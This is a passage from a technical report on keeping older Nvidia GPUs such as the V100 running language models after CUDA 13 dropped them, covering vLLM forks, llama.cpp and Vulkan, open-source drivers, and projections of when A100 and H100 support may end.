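| 1Cat-vLLM | V100 | 1CatAI | CUDA 12.8 | Version 1.2.2 in use after 14 August 2026 |
| GooseLLM | V100 | haohervchb | CUDA 12.8 | After 21 April 2026 |
| vLLM-2080Ti-Definitive | RTX 2080 Ti | weicj | vLLM 0.21.0, PyTorch 2.11, CUDA 12.8 | After 21 April 2026 |
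| vllm-gfx906 | MI50 | nlzy | vLLM 0.11.2, PyTorch 2.9, ROCm 6.3 | 8 December 2025 |
| vllm-ci | Pascal | sasha0552 | vLLM and modified Triton | Archived 10 August 2024 |

(ROCm is AMD's counterpart to CUDA. The April and August dates are the release dates of the newest models that people are known to have run on the three forks.)

The V100 forks cannot move to CUDA 13, and PyTorch 2.10 is the last release whose CUDA 12.8 build contains Volta code. 1CatAI and haohervchb could switch to the CUDA 12.6 wheels, but PyTorch 2.14 is the last release to offer them. weicj could move the RTX 2080 Ti fork to CUDA 13 whenever it seemed worth the work.

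An unmaintained fork can stop working even if its code stays the same. GooseLLM's code has not changed, but new users may no longer be able to install a working copy on a V100. The first command in its installation instructions installs the newest PyTorch available for CUDA 12.8, without naming a version. That used to be 2.10, which works on a V100, but is now 2.11, which contains no Volta code. The installation therefore fails on a V100 unless the next command, which installs a list of required packages, replaces 2.11 with an older version.

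The forks also depend on code from other projects. 1CatAI includes a copy of LMDeploy's source code, so later changes to LMDeploy cannot break the fork, but bug fixes do not arrive automatically. GooseLLM takes its build process from 1CatAI and its attention kernel from ai-bond. The RTX 2080 Ti fork uses FlashInfer, a library that the official vLLM stopped listing for Turing cards in 2026, so weicj may have to restore that support before moving to a newer version.

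Borrowing code saves much work, but an undetected mistake in one kernel can spread to several projects, and few people are available to find it. According to *SourcePulse's profile of 1Cat-vLLM*, 1CatAI does most of the work on that fork, and each of the others seems to depend largely on one person. Users do help, and weicj's fork received 24 pull requests (proposed code changes) and 34 problem reports in one month. But someone still has to review them, and an unpaid maintainer can stop at any time.

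When a maintainer stops updating a fork, it can still run the models it already supports but no longer receives security fixes. For example, nlzy's last recorded update, to vLLM 0.11.2, came before the security fix in vLLM 0.20.0. A hobbyist with a machine at home may accept this risk more readily than a university.

### How long does a new model take to reach a fork?

The official vLLM project often supports a model on the day it is released. In the autumn of 2026, it announced same-day support for Mistral Large 4, Kimi K3.1 Pro and many others. How long a fork takes to add a new model depends mostly on whether the model reuses a design the fork already supports.

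Qwen3.8-27B came out on 14 August 2026, according to Vultr's *Qwen3.8 27B* page, and its design was familiar. vLLM (2026) explains that the largest Qwen3.8 model uses the Qwen3.5 architecture, which vLLM had supported since March. 1CatAI's published settings cover only Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6, but version 1.2.2 of the fork could also run Qwen3.8-27B. philbert440 had published compressed weights by 15 August, though the V100 measurements are undated. V100 owners therefore waited less than four months, and possibly only a few days.

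Max73333 got the same model running on a V100 without a fork. Vultr lists vLLM 0.27.0 as the minimum for Qwen3.8-27B, but Max73333 modified version 0.18, which still officially supported the V100. The main changes were to point vLLM to existing model code, turn off image processing and remove a check that stopped CUDA graphs from starting, none of which required a new kernel. A V100 owner who can read Python could plausibly do the same for another model with a familiar design, though finding the right lines to change might take days.

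Adding a different family of models takes longer. nlzy's fork added support for GLM-4.5, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, on 24 August 2025, about four weeks after the model's release. An outside contributor helped, and the main task was to copy existing code from the official vLLM into an older version.

The forks may never support models that need new kernels. DeepSeek V4, MiniMax M3 and Kimi K3 rely on special attention kernels, and neither V100 fork lists any of them, though most such models are too large for a few V100s anyway. The forks also don't list Flint, which vLLM has supported since October 2026. That omission is more telling, because Flint would be useful to someone with a single V100. At 4 bits, its 40 billion parameters would take up about 20 GB and fit on one card, and it uses only 2.5 billion of them per token.

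Forks also fall behind on general improvements to vLLM. The RTX 2080 Ti fork builds on version 0.21.0, while the official project had reached 0.34.0 by late November 2026. Catching up can make a fork slower at first. When nlzy moved the MI50 fork to vLLM's new V1 engine in July 2025, users reported that it had become much slower. nlzy went back to the old engine in August, then returned to V1 in September with different settings. nlzy had little choice by then, because the official project removed the old engine the following month.

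### vLLM's move to a stable PyTorch interface

Until recently, PyTorch's compiled C++ code had no stable application binary interface (ABI), the conventions that let one compiled program call another. According to PyTorch's *LibTorch ABI Stable Plans 2026*, libraries that use this code, including vLLM, therefore needed a separate build for every PyTorch release. PyTorch's developers have since introduced a limited set of functions that stay compatible between releases. On 6 November 2026, vLLM (2026) announced that its CUDA code and compiled dependencies now use these functions, so users can upgrade to a compatible PyTorch without rebuilding vLLM.

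This should save fork maintainers some work. A V100 maintainer could compile the kernels once and let users choose among several PyTorch versions, including the CUDA 12.6 wheel of 2.14 if the kernels work with it. Maintainers could also publish their V100 kernels as a separate package for several forks to share. 1CatAI already distributes its attention kernel in a separate wheel, but would first have to rewrite any parts that call PyTorch functions outside the stable set.

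However, the new interface does not add V100 machine code to vLLM's official wheels, because the CUDA 13 compiler cannot produce it. To benefit from the interface, 1CatAI and haohervchb would have to move their forks to a version of vLLM from after it dropped V100 support and make that version compile with CUDA 12 again.

Much of the maintenance is also unrelated to PyTorch. vLLM's developers often change how the engine chooses backends, manages the KV cache and loads models, and a fork that modifies the same code has to be adjusted each time. Two of Max73333's changes were adjustments of this kind. A stable interface makes forks easier to rebuild but does little to help with these changes.

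### Could AI systems write the missing kernels?

AI agents already help write and optimise GPU kernels for vLLM. In October 2026, Benjamin Chislett of Nvidia described on the project's blog how agents had helped speed up Kimi K3 on the GB300, one of Nvidia's newest systems. Chislett advised limiting the scope of each change, testing that the results are correct and publishing benchmarks that others can repeat. In another vLLM post that month, engineers reported that agents had made Beam-1.0, a 501-billion-parameter model, generate each token 2.71 times as fast.

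Porting a kernel to an older GPU suits an AI agent because the agent can check its own work. A programmer who wanted sparse attention on a V100 could give an agent the official kernel, a slow but reliable version in ordinary PyTorch, and access to the card. The agent would replace the instructions the V100 lacks, choose tiles that fit in its shared memory, and compare the kernel's output with that of the slow version. Once the results matched, it could try other tile sizes and keep the fastest. The programmer would still need to choose tests that cover long texts and unusually large numbers, since a kernel that overflows only on rare prompts could pass a simple comparison.

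No comparable results exist yet for the older cards. 1CatAI and haohervchb do not mention AI-written code on their project pages, although programmers often use coding agents without saying so. In the October examples, professional engineers worked on new hardware, where even a small speed-up can save a company a lot of money. Nobody has a similar commercial reason to optimise a kernel for the V100, but an agent could make the job cheap enough for a hobbyist or a university group.

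Agents could also take over routine maintenance, such as applying a fork's changes to each new vLLM release and fixing whatever no longer compiles. This might help V100 owners more than any single kernel, because a fork needs this work again with every release and most forks have only one or two people to do it. Testing each version would still require a V100, and software can't increase the card's 32 GB of memory or its bandwidth of 900 GB per second.

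## Can other compilers, runtimes and drivers replace Nvidia's?

Owners of older Nvidia GPUs can do without Nvidia's compiler and much of its library code, but they still need its driver to run a card at full speed. The open-source program llama.cpp can run language models on Maxwell, Pascal and Volta cards without any part of the CUDA Toolkit. These cards also have an independent open-source driver, but on most of them it can't raise the clock speed above its low starting level, because doing so requires firmware signed by Nvidia.

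| Layer | Alternative | Does it work on a V100 in 2026? | What still comes from Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler | Rust, through LLVM | Yes | Driver |
| Compiler | Mojo | Yes, with an older Nvidia assembler | Assembler and driver |
| Runtime | llama.cpp with CUDA | Yes, if compiled with CUDA 12 | Toolkit and driver |
| Runtime | llama.cpp with Vulkan | It should | Driver |
| Driver | Nouveau with NVK | Probably, but very slowly | Signed firmware |

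### Compilers that produce PTX

LLVM is an open-source set of compiler components that many programming languages share. It can produce PTX, Nvidia's intermediate code, without Nvidia's compiler. Suppose a developer uses the Rust language to write a kernel that adds two lists of numbers on a V100:

1. The Rust compiler turns the source code into LLVM's own intermediate form.
2. LLVM turns that into PTX for compute capability 7.0.
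3. When the program starts, driver 580 translates the PTX into V100 machine code.

The CUDA 13 compiler can't build this program for a V100, but the developer doesn't need it.

Rust could target GPUs as old as compute capability 2.0 through version 1.96, according to its documentation. Version 1.97, scheduled for July 2026, raises the minimum to 7.0. That excludes Maxwell and Pascal but keeps Volta, which Nvidia had already removed from its own compiler. Kjeka (2026) explains in *Raising the baseline for the `nvptx64-nvidia-cuda` target* that bugs could crash the compiler or make it produce wrong code from valid programs, and that keeping the older cards would have taken substantial effort. A reviewer of the code change, kjetilkjeka's *NVPTX* (2026), suggested telling users that the minimum would probably rise again. Rust's developers can set a different limit from Nvidia's, but they have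 the same reasons to drop old hardware.

Other compilers rely on more of Nvidia's software. Modular used to pass PTX from its Mojo compiler to the driver, as in the Rust example. This made the first run of a model unpredictable, because the driver compiled each kernel only when the model first needed it. Modular then built an Nvidia library into Mojo to produce the machine code in advance. When Modular updated this library to CUDA 13, Mojo lost support for every card older than Turing. Users can restore support by installing an older version of ptxas, Nvidia's stand-alone PTX assembler, and pointing Mojo to it with an environment variable.

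Triton, the language behind vLLM's fallback attention kernels, also produces PTX through LLVM and then runs ptxas. In 2025, its project page listed compute capability 8.0 as the official minimum for Nvidia cards. Triton kernels do run on Turing cards, but owners can't count on the developers to fix problems there.

A different compiler mainly helps people who write new kernels. It doesn't supply replacements for cuBLAS and cuDNN, and most of the kernels in PyTorch and vLLM are written in CUDA C++, not Rust or Mojo. Clang, LLVM's C++ compiler, can compile CUDA C++, but it needs header files and libraries from an Nvidia toolkit. Someone who just wants to run a language model on an old card needs a complete runtime.

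### How llama.cpp reaches older cards

llama.cpp depends on very little other software. Its README describes llama.cpp as a plain C/C++ program without dependencies, with its own CUDA kernels for Nvidia GPUs. It doesn't use PyTorch, so the PyTorch team's decisions about wheels don't affect it. It can also store weights in anything from 1.5 to 8 bits and leave part of a model to the processor if the GPU has too little memory.

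The program builds on the ggml library. Bolz, an Nvidia engineer, says in slides from February 2026 that a developer describes a model to ggml as a graph of operations, such as matrix multiplications, and the library computes the result. Separate backends carry out the operations on different hardware, and each backend reports which ones it supports. ggml can split the graph between backends, so the computer's main processor can run operations that the GPU backend lacks. This is slow, but the model still runs. If a new model uses only operations that ggml already has, it can work on a GTX 1080 Ti as soon as it works on an RTX 5090.

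The CUDA backend of llama.cpp contains several versions of important kernels, for cards with different instructions. Compute capability 6.1 introduced an instruction that multiplies four pairs of 8-bit integers and adds up the products, which suits compressed weights. The backend uses this instruction and Tensor Cores on cards that have them, and it also has attention kernels that don't need Tensor Cores.

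When users compile llama.cpp on their own machine, the build normally targets the GPU installed there. A build meant for other machines includes, by default, PTX for compute capabilities 5.0, 6.1 and 7.0 if it is compiled with CUDA 12, which covers every card from Maxwell to Volta. With CUDA 13, the list starts at 7.5. The CUDA backend also uses the cuBLAS library for some large matrix multiplications, so a V100 owner needs the CUDA 12 versions of both the compiler and cuBLAS.

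Vulkan removes the need for the CUDA toolkit. It is an open standard for using GPUs from different companies, mainly for graphics, but it can also run general calculations. llama.cpp's developers compile its Vulkan kernels into an intermediate code called SPIR-V, which the graphics driver translates into machine code for the installed card. SPIR-V does the same job as PTX, but the compiler that produces it doesn't come from Nvidia. As long as Nvidia's driver supports Vulkan on a card, a new version of llama.cpp can run on it without CUDA code for that generation of GPU.

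Two other open-source runtimes work without the CUDA Toolkit. MLC LLM compiles models for several interfaces, including Vulkan. tinygrad, a small neural-network framework, generates its own kernels and can run them through OpenCL, another open standard that Nvidia's driver supports. But llama.cpp has many more published results on old cards, so its performance on them is easier to judge.

### Old cards can still disappear from prebuilt packages

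Many people use llama.cpp through other programs that are easier to install, whose makers choose which GPUs to support. Chan reports in *$200 Modded Tesla V100 for Local AI in 2026* that Ollama, one of the most popular, dropped Volta in version 0.30. V100 owners who install it now get an error about an invalid kernel image. LM Studio, a desktop program for running models, has the same problem. Chan recommends compiling llama.cpp from source with compute capability 7.0 as a target, or staying on Ollama 0.24.

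Packagers can also drop support for a card before the program's developers do. *Running Ollama with older GPUs on CachyOS*, on bisko-be.pages.dev, reports that one user's copy of Ollama 0.17.4 on CachyOS Linux contained code only for compute capability 7.5 and higher, although Chan had found that official versions up to 0.24 worked on a V100. The package's target list included 11.0, which only CUDA 13 uses, so whoever built it had probably moved to that toolkit.

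Such an omission can be easy to reverse. Docker's build of llama.cpp gave owners of GTX 10-series (Pascal) cards "no compatible GPU found" errors until July 2026, when *fix(cuda): add Pascal GPU architecture support to llama.cpp build* (lohitkolluri, 2026) added Pascal to the build settings, with no kernel changes needed. Packagers can do this for as long as they keep a CUDA 12 build. According to *Building DLLs*, a page in its documentation, Mozilla.ai still used CUDA 12.9.1 for the Windows version of llamafile, which packs llama.cpp and a model into one file. The same build includes Vulkan.

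### Speed on Pascal and Volta

A language model first processes the prompt and then generates the answer. An old card can perform well at one stage and poorly at the other, because processing the prompt depends mostly on how fast the GPU multiplies matrices, while generating the answer depends mostly on memory bandwidth.

remotebrowser, in *GTX 1080 Ti for Local LLM*, used llama.cpp's own test program, llama-bench, which times the two stages separately. Chan quotes results from llama.cpp users for a V100 with 16 GB. kreier, in *Penta GPU server i3 6100*, combined four Pascal cards with 30 GB of memory between them. The P100 figure comes from Database Mart's *Benchmarking LLMs on Ollama with Nvidia Tesla P100*, published by a company that rents out these cards.

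| Hardware | Model | Reading, tokens per second | Writing, tokens per second | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 1080 Ti | Llama 2 7B | 1,084 | 62 | remotebrowser |
| P100 | Llama 2 13B | Not given | 29 | Database Mart |
| Four Pascal cards | Nemotron 3 Nano, 30B | Not given | About 40 | kreier |
| V100, 16 GB | gpt-oss-20b | 3,527 | 118 | Chan |

The models differ too much for their speeds to be compared directly. Nemotron 3 Nano and gpt-oss-20b are mixtures of experts, so they generate text faster than their size suggests. But all four speeds are high enough for one person to converse with the model.

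The V100 ran gpt-oss-20b in MXFP4, the 4-bit format that vLLM's Marlin kernels support only on Ampere or newer GPUs. This was possible because llama.cpp has its own MXFP4 kernels. With a 16,384-token prompt, the V100 still processed 2,769 tokens per second, so the user would wait about six seconds for the answer to begin.

In another test that Chan reports, the V100 generated text only 42% faster than an RTX 3060, a consumer Ampere card, despite having 2.5 times the memory bandwidth, so llama.cpp was not using the V100's bandwidth as fully as it could. A mixture-of-experts model reads few weights per token, so fixed overhead such as starting each kernel probably took up a larger share of the time.

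Pascal cards have no Tensor Cores, so they take much longer to read prompts than cards that do. In the online discussion of eso_logic's *Benchmarking 15 "E-Waste" GPUs with Modern Workloads*, one owner of six Tesla P4s reported generating 7 to 12 tokens per second with models of 20 to 30 billion parameters, but loading a long prompt took minutes instead of seconds. Another participant ran Qwen3.6-27B, a 2026 model, at 14 to 16 tokens per second on two Pascal workstation cards. These reports are informal but consistent with what the hardware can do. Such a set-up is tolerable for chat but tedious for a coding assistant, which may reread thousands of lines before each answer.

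Most Pascal cards also lack fast 16-bit arithmetic. *Repurposing Enterprise GPUs* explains that a Tesla P40 must process bfloat16 with 32-bit operations, but that llama.cpp avoids most of this problem by using compressed models and converting the numbers itself.

The P100 is an exception on 16-bit arithmetic, but it did worse than expected. Database Mart measured 33 to 35 tokens per second with models of about 7 billion parameters. That is a little over half of remotebrowser's result on the GTX 1080 Ti, even though the P100 has about 50% more memory bandwidth. One possible reason is that the P100 has compute capability 6.0 and lacks the 8-bit integer instruction introduced in 6.1. The two tests also used different models and software, which could explain part of the gap.

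### CUDA or Vulkan, llama.cpp or vLLM?

Vulkan seems to be nearly as fast as CUDA on new cards. lafabrique-ai's *Blackwell GPUs for Local LLMs* compared the two backends on eight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and found their speeds within 5 to 15% of each other. In *ramalama/mesa*, airlied (2025) tested llama.cpp with open and proprietary drivers on cards including an RTX 5080, and links CUDA's lead in generating text mainly to CUDA graphs. llama.cpp's developers could narrow the gap by combining several small operations into one kernel.

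Results from Blackwell cards may not carry over to older ones. Pascal cards have no Tensor Cores, which removes one possible advantage of CUDA over Vulkan. On a V100, the difference between the two depends largely on how well the Vulkan kernels use the card's early Tensor Cores, and it would mostly affect prompt processing. An owner can build llama.cpp with each backend and compare them using llama-bench, which takes less time than looking for someone else's results on the same card.

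With a single user, memory bandwidth sets the same upper limit on generation speed for llama.cpp and vLLM. Better kernels could bring either program closer to that limit, and only a method such as multi-token prediction could exceed it.

The choice of engine matters more with several users. An engine that processes their requests together reads the weights once for all of them, which is why philbert440's V100s slowed down so little for each user when they handled four requests at once. llama.cpp's server can also combine requests, but its developers have worked mainly on the single-user case. When Nvidia engineers added CUDA graphs to llama.cpp, they first supported only one request at a time, which they called a key use case. vLLM's developers designed it for many simultaneous users from the start, and it assigns memory for the KV cache in small blocks as each conversation grows.

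A researcher with one V100 will therefore probably find llama.cpp easier and about as fast. A university group that serves a class of students has a better reason to put up with a vLLM fork. This advice is based on how the two engines work, and testing both on the same V100 with, say, 16 simultaneous requests could change it.

### The open-source driver and signed firmware

All of these compilers and runtimes normally use Nvidia's driver. The main alternative is Nouveau, an open-source driver in the Linux kernel. It works with NVK, an open-source Vulkan driver in the Mesa graphics project. NVK includes its own compiler for Nvidia machine code, so it needs neither PTX nor Nvidia's assembler. In principle, someone could run llama.cpp's Vulkan backend on an old Nvidia card with open-source code down to the firmware.

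Mesa's NVK driver supports Nvidia's Maxwell, Pascal and Volta cards. Ekstrand (2025), in *NVK enabled for Maxwell, Pascal, and Volta GPUs*, announced that it had passed the official Vulkan 1.3 tests on all three generations, and according to Mesa's *NVK* documentation it now meets version 1.4. The Volta card in Ekstrand's announcement is the TITAN V, which has the same chip as the V100. Data-centre cards may get less testing, though. According to Collabora's *Mesa 25.2 brings new hardware support for Nouveau users*, most NVK developers couldn't test their support for Hopper because they have no access to a Hopper card.

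Clock speed is the main obstacle. A GPU starts at a low speed, and the driver normally raises it when there is work to do. From the second generation of Maxwell cards onwards, only firmware signed by Nvidia can change the clocks. Nvidia hasn't released suitable firmware that Nouveau could load, as a participant in the Phoronix forum thread *Will this work evolve to support older kepler chipset?* explains. Ekstrand says most Maxwell, Pascal and Volta cards are therefore "stuck forever at boot clocks" and barely fast enough to draw a desktop.

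Nouveau's status page says there is "little hope" of a solution for the chips it calls GM20x, GP10x and GV100. The M40, P100 and V100 use these chips, as do the GTX 980 and GTX 1080 Ti. A few early Maxwell cards, such as the GTX 750 Ti, are exempt from the signature requirement, and their owners can set the speed by hand.

If a V100 ran at a quarter of its normal clock speed, a language model would take at least 24 seconds to read the prompt that took six. If the memory also ran slowly, the model would write more slowly too. Outsiders can write a missing kernel, but they can't fix this problem because they don't have Nvidia's signing key. Nvidia could fix it by publishing signed firmware that Nouveau can use.

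Turing cards avoid the problem because they contain a GPU System Processor (GSP), a small processor that manages power and clock speed. Nouveau can load the signed firmware that Nvidia supplies for the GSP, so an open-source driver can run these cards at full speed. Nvidia's open kernel modules, the published source code for the part of its driver that runs inside the Linux kernel, also rely on the GSP, so they support cards from Turing onward but not the older V100.

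Nova, a newer open-source driver written in Rust, follows the same pattern. In January 2026 an Nvidia engineer posted patches to a Linux mailing list, archived by LWN.net, that gave it basic Turing support. Two months earlier, Phoronix's *Open-Source Nouveau+NVK vs. NVIDIA 580 Linux Gaming/Graphics & Compute Driver Performance* had described Nova as not yet ready for ordinary users. When Nvidia drops Turing from its own driver, T4 owners should therefore have a much better alternative than V100 owners do, although that alternative will still contain Nvidia's firmware.

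### Running a V100 after driver support ends

Nvidia plans to stop fixing driver branch 580 in mid-2028. The driver has no built-in shutoff on that date, and V100 owners would have several ways to keep using their cards.

| Set-up | Likely speed | What could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 580 with saved copies of vLLM or PyTorch | Full | The owner needs a newer model |
| Driver 580 with new llama.cpp, compiled with CUDA 12 | Full | llama.cpp's source code starts to require CUDA 13 |
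| Driver 580 with new llama.cpp through Vulkan | Probably somewhat lower | llama.cpp needs Vulkan features that the driver lacks |
| Nouveau and NVK with new llama.cpp | Very low | The developers of Nouveau or NVK drop Volta |

The Vulkan build could let the V100 keep running new models after llama.cpp's developers drop support for CUDA 12, provided that driver 580 still runs on the owner's system.

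A Linux kernel upgrade is the most likely thing to stop an older Nvidia driver from working. Part of the driver runs inside the kernel, and the installer compiles a thin layer of source code to connect Nvidia's precompiled binary to the kernel version on the machine. Linux developers keep the kernel compatible with ordinary programs, but they change its internal functions freely. If a new kernel renames or removes a function that this layer calls, the layer no longer compiles and the GPU is unavailable until someone edits the code. Nvidia makes these edits for as long as it supports the driver branch.

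Volunteers can take over some of this work because Nvidia supplies the connecting layer as source code. By patching it, they have kept the older 390 and 470 driver branches working on newer kernels. They can't fix security holes in the binary part, so an owner who relies on these patches should still keep untrusted users off the machine.

The owner can also delay the problem by choosing an operating system that keeps one kernel version for many years. Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10 and free equivalents such as AlmaLinux 10 are due to get security fixes until 2035. But their developers copy newer code into the old kernel, so even a minor update could break the driver. It therefore makes sense to keep the previous kernel installed as a fallback.

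Smaller upgrades can cause trouble too. In the Nvidia forum thread *Latest V100 Driver*, an AlmaLinux 10.1 user describes installing driver 590, which Nvidia's search page had offered for the V100. The installation ended with a message that the driver "will ignore this GPU" and that the card needs the 580 branch. Owners can avoid this by setting their package manager to stay on 580. A newer C++ compiler can also prevent CUDA 12 from building programs, since each CUDA toolkit supports host compilers only up to a certain version.

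Containers help with the compiler problem. A container packages a program with its own libraries and compilers but shares the host's kernel, including the part of the driver that runs in the kernel. The university group could build new versions of llama.cpp in a container with CUDA 12 and a compatible compiler, while the host stays on driver 580 and an old kernel. A container can't keep the driver working if the host moves to a kernel that is incompatible with it.

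## How much computing power does lost support affect, and when would it reach the A100 and H100?

The GPUs that Nvidia stopped supporting in CUDA 13 probably provide well under 1% of the world's AI computing power. If Nvidia keeps to its past timing, it will end support for the A100 between about 2028 and 2031 and for the H100 between about 2030 and 2033. By then, these chips will probably make up only a small part of the total, because companies are installing newer ones quickly.

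### How many V100s equal one H100?

The table compares data-centre GPUs by their peak 16-bit arithmetic and memory bandwidth, using Nvidia's specifications. The last two columns show how many of each card it takes to match one H100.

| GPU | 16-bit arithmetic, TFLOP/s | Bandwidth, GB/s | Cards per H100, arithmetic | Cards per H100, bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 (Pascal) | 21 | 732 | 47 | 4.6 |
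| V100 (Volta) | 125 | 900 | 7.9 | 3.7 |
| T4 (Turing) | 65 | 320 | 15 | 10 |
| A100, 80 GB (Ampere) | 312 | 2,039 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| H100 (Hopper) | 989 | 3,350 | 1 | 1 |

Generating text depends mostly on memory bandwidth, so an old card is more useful for running a chatbot than for training models. The V100 falls further behind when a model can use 8-bit numbers, which double the H100's speed. The V100's Tensor Cores have no 8-bit mode, so one H100 is then about as fast as 16 V100s.

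Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on 16,384 H100s. To match their peak 16-bit speed, a company would need about 130,000 V100s. At 300 watts each, the V100s would draw 39 megawatts, compared with 11 for the H100s. The company would also have to connect eight times as many cards.

### The installed base by generation

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's growth, has published the best public estimate of computing power by GPU generation. The estimate covers Nvidia's data-centre GPUs at the end of 2024, eight months before CUDA 13 was released. The table converts the results into H100 equivalents, meaning the number of H100s that would have the same total peak 16-bit speed.

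| Generation | H100 equivalents | Share of Nvidia total |
|---|---|---|
| Maxwell | No estimate | No estimate |
| Pascal | 2,200 | 0.06% |
| Volta | 82,000 | 2% |
| Turing | 140 | 0.004% |
| Ampere | 830,000 | 21% |
| Hopper | 3,000,000 | 77% |

Epoch AI began with a list of large computing clusters and the GPUs in each, which account for only about a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre sales. It assumed that other buyers chose the same mix of GPUs in each quarter, and scaled the numbers up to match Nvidia's reported revenue. The 90% confidence interval for the total is about 3.6 to 4.8 million H100 equivalents, but the uncertainty for a single generation is larger.

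The Ampere figure corresponds to about 2.6 million A100s. A later dataset from Epoch AI, based on Nvidia's revenue and chip prices, puts sales of the A100 and its Chinese version, the A800, at only about one million in 2022 and 2023. Adding the 700,000 from before 2022 implied by the first estimate gives a total of 1.7 million, rather than 2.6 million. The Volta figure could easily have an error of similar size.

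The Volta figure corresponds to about 650,000 V100s, many of which have probably stopped working. Epoch AI assumed that GPUs last five years on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 years, but its published figures for individual generations don't seem to subtract failed cards. The Pascal figure stays the same from mid-2018 to the end of 2024, by which time most of those cards should have failed. Applying the assumed lifespans to Epoch AI's record of V100 installations would leave about 440,000 working cards at the end of 2024 and 110,000 at the end of 2026. These estimates are probably too low, because the studies behind the five-year average counted some faults that didn't destroy the GPU. A reasonable range for the number still working in late 2026 is 110,000 to 650,000.

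The Turing figure is much too low to be useful because it comes from a single cluster of workstation cards and leaves out the T4, which cloud companies installed widely. The list of clusters favours very large sites, and T4s tend to be spread across many data centres. One million T4s would equal about 66,000 H100s, so even a large number of missing cards would add only a percent or two to the old chips' share.

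Epoch AI also leaves out gaming cards, which Nvidia sold in far greater numbers. Ten million cards as fast as the GTX 1080 Ti would equal about 114,000 H100s in arithmetic speed, more than the V100 estimate. But most gaming cards are in separate homes, so they would be hard to combine to train a large model. They matter mainly to people who want to run a small model themselves.

These shares compare old Nvidia chips only with other Nvidia chips. By late 2025, companies had bought AI chips from all the main designers equivalent to more than 15 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that this total is based on 8-bit arithmetic, so the V100s count as about 41,000 H100s, or 0.3% of the total. A 16-bit conversion would raise their share to 0.5%.

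The share has fallen further since then. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year, which would bring the total to about 39 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2026. The V100s would then make up 0.1 to 0.2% even if none had failed. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped Google's TPU chips with the capacity of two million H100s, or the equivalent of every remaining V100 about every four days.

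### Where are the remaining V100s?

Large owners have been retiring their V100s. In November 2024, Oak Ridge National Laboratory shut down Summit, which was the world's fastest supercomputer when it opened in 2018. Its 27,648 V100s had about the same peak computing power as 3,500 H100s. Microsoft withdrew its V100-based NCv3 virtual machines in September 2025, a month after CUDA 13 came out. Amazon and Google were still renting out V100s that year.

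Large data centres have a good reason to replace V100s even when the software still works, because V100s use more than three times as much power as H100s for the same peak arithmetic. A company that can't get more power for a site can therefore triple the site's computing capacity by replacing them with H100s.

The same card can still be a bargain second-hand. A V100 running all year at 300 watts uses about 2,600 kWh, which costs $260 at 10 cents per kWh. That is more than the $200 price of the card in Chan's test, but far less than the price of an H100. The remaining V100s are therefore likely to move from large clouds to universities, small companies and hobbyists, with fewer engineers to deal with lost support.

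### Past removals and the dates they suggest

Nvidia has taken eight to 11 years to remove a generation from the toolkit. It dropped support for Kepler, the generation before Maxwell, in two steps, starting with the earliest Kepler chips.

| Generation | First release | Removal | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kepler, compute capability 3.0 | 2012 | CUDA 11.0, 2020 | 8 |
| Kepler, compute capability 3.5 | 2012 | CUDA 12.0, 2022 | 10 |
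| Maxwell | 2014 | CUDA 13.0, 2025 | 11 |
| Pascal | 2016 | CUDA 13.0, 2025 | 9 |
| Volta | 2017 | CUDA 13.0, 2025 | 8 |

The projection below adds eight to 11 years to the release dates of later generations. The last column assumes that driver security fixes continue for three years after removal, as Nvidia plans for Volta.

| Generation | First release | Removal from toolkit | End of driver fixes |
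|---|---|---|---|
| Turing | 2018 | 2026–2029 | 2029–2032 |
| Ampere (A100) | 2020 | 2028–2031 | 2031–2034 |
| Hopper (H100) | 2022 | 2030–2033 | 2033–2036 |
| Blackwell (B200) | 2024 | 2032–2035 | 2035–2038 |

Nvidia made all of these removals in major CUDA versions, so future removals are more likely in years when a major version comes out. CUDA 11, 12 and 13 came out a little over two and a half years apart. At that pace, CUDA 14 would arrive in 2028, CUDA 15 in late 2030 or early 2031 and CUDA 16 in 2033. Nvidia could drop Turing in CUDA 14, Ampere in CUDA 15 and Hopper in CUDA 16, which would put the A100 and H100 towards the end of their ranges. It could also drop Turing and Ampere together in 2028, as it did with three generations in 2025.

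Counting from the last sales gives somewhat earlier dates. Epoch AI's estimate for Volta stops growing in early 2021, about four and a half years before CUDA 13 dropped Volta. A100 sales had almost ended by late 2023, according to Epoch AI's account of its sales data, so the same interval would put the end of A100 support in mid-2028. In late 2025, Nvidia was still selling the H100 and the H200, a Hopper chip with more memory, and it was due to sell the H200 in China in 2026. Hopper would therefore lose support in 2030 or 2031.

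These projections are based on very little evidence. They draw only on Nvidia's decisions, and the lags for Maxwell, Pascal and Volta all come from the same decision in 2025. Nvidia made most of its earlier decisions when data-centre GPUs were a much smaller business. A forecast for the H100 could easily be wrong by three years in either direction.

Nvidia sets support periods for driver branches but doesn't seem to promise a fixed term for each GPU generation. Kenney (2026), in *How Long Do Nvidia GPUs Get Software Updates?*, says software support typically lasts six years, or slightly longer for some cards. This is too low for the generations Nvidia has just dropped. The GTX 980 received regular driver updates for 11 years and the GTX 1080 for nine.

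### Would Nvidia keep the A100 and H100 longer?

Ending support for Hopper GPUs would affect more customers than ending it for the V100. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had sold four million Hopper GPUs for about $100 billion by October 2025, not counting China. That is at least six times the number of V100s still in existence. Many of the buyers are also among the likeliest buyers of Nvidia's new chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia would have to take a complaint from any of them seriously.

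A long support period also helps Nvidia sell new GPUs. A buyer will pay more for a card that still has a good resale value after five years, and a bank will lend more against it. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports that AI companies want more chips than they can get. While this shortage lasts, Nvidia has little need to push customers to upgrade, and customers have a reason to keep older chips running.

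However, the A100 and H100 may get no special treatment. The largest cloud companies can maintain their own software builds for old GPUs, so they may not press Nvidia for longer support. If demand for new chips weakens, Nvidia will have more to gain from getting customers to upgrade. The H100 will also be awkward to support because its fastest kernels run only on Hopper GPUs, whereas many kernels written for the A100 also run on later generations. Library developers might therefore stop improving H100 kernels while they still support the older A100.

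The second half of each range seems more likely, with the A100 losing toolkit support around 2030 and the H100 around 2033.

### What happens when an owner stops updating?

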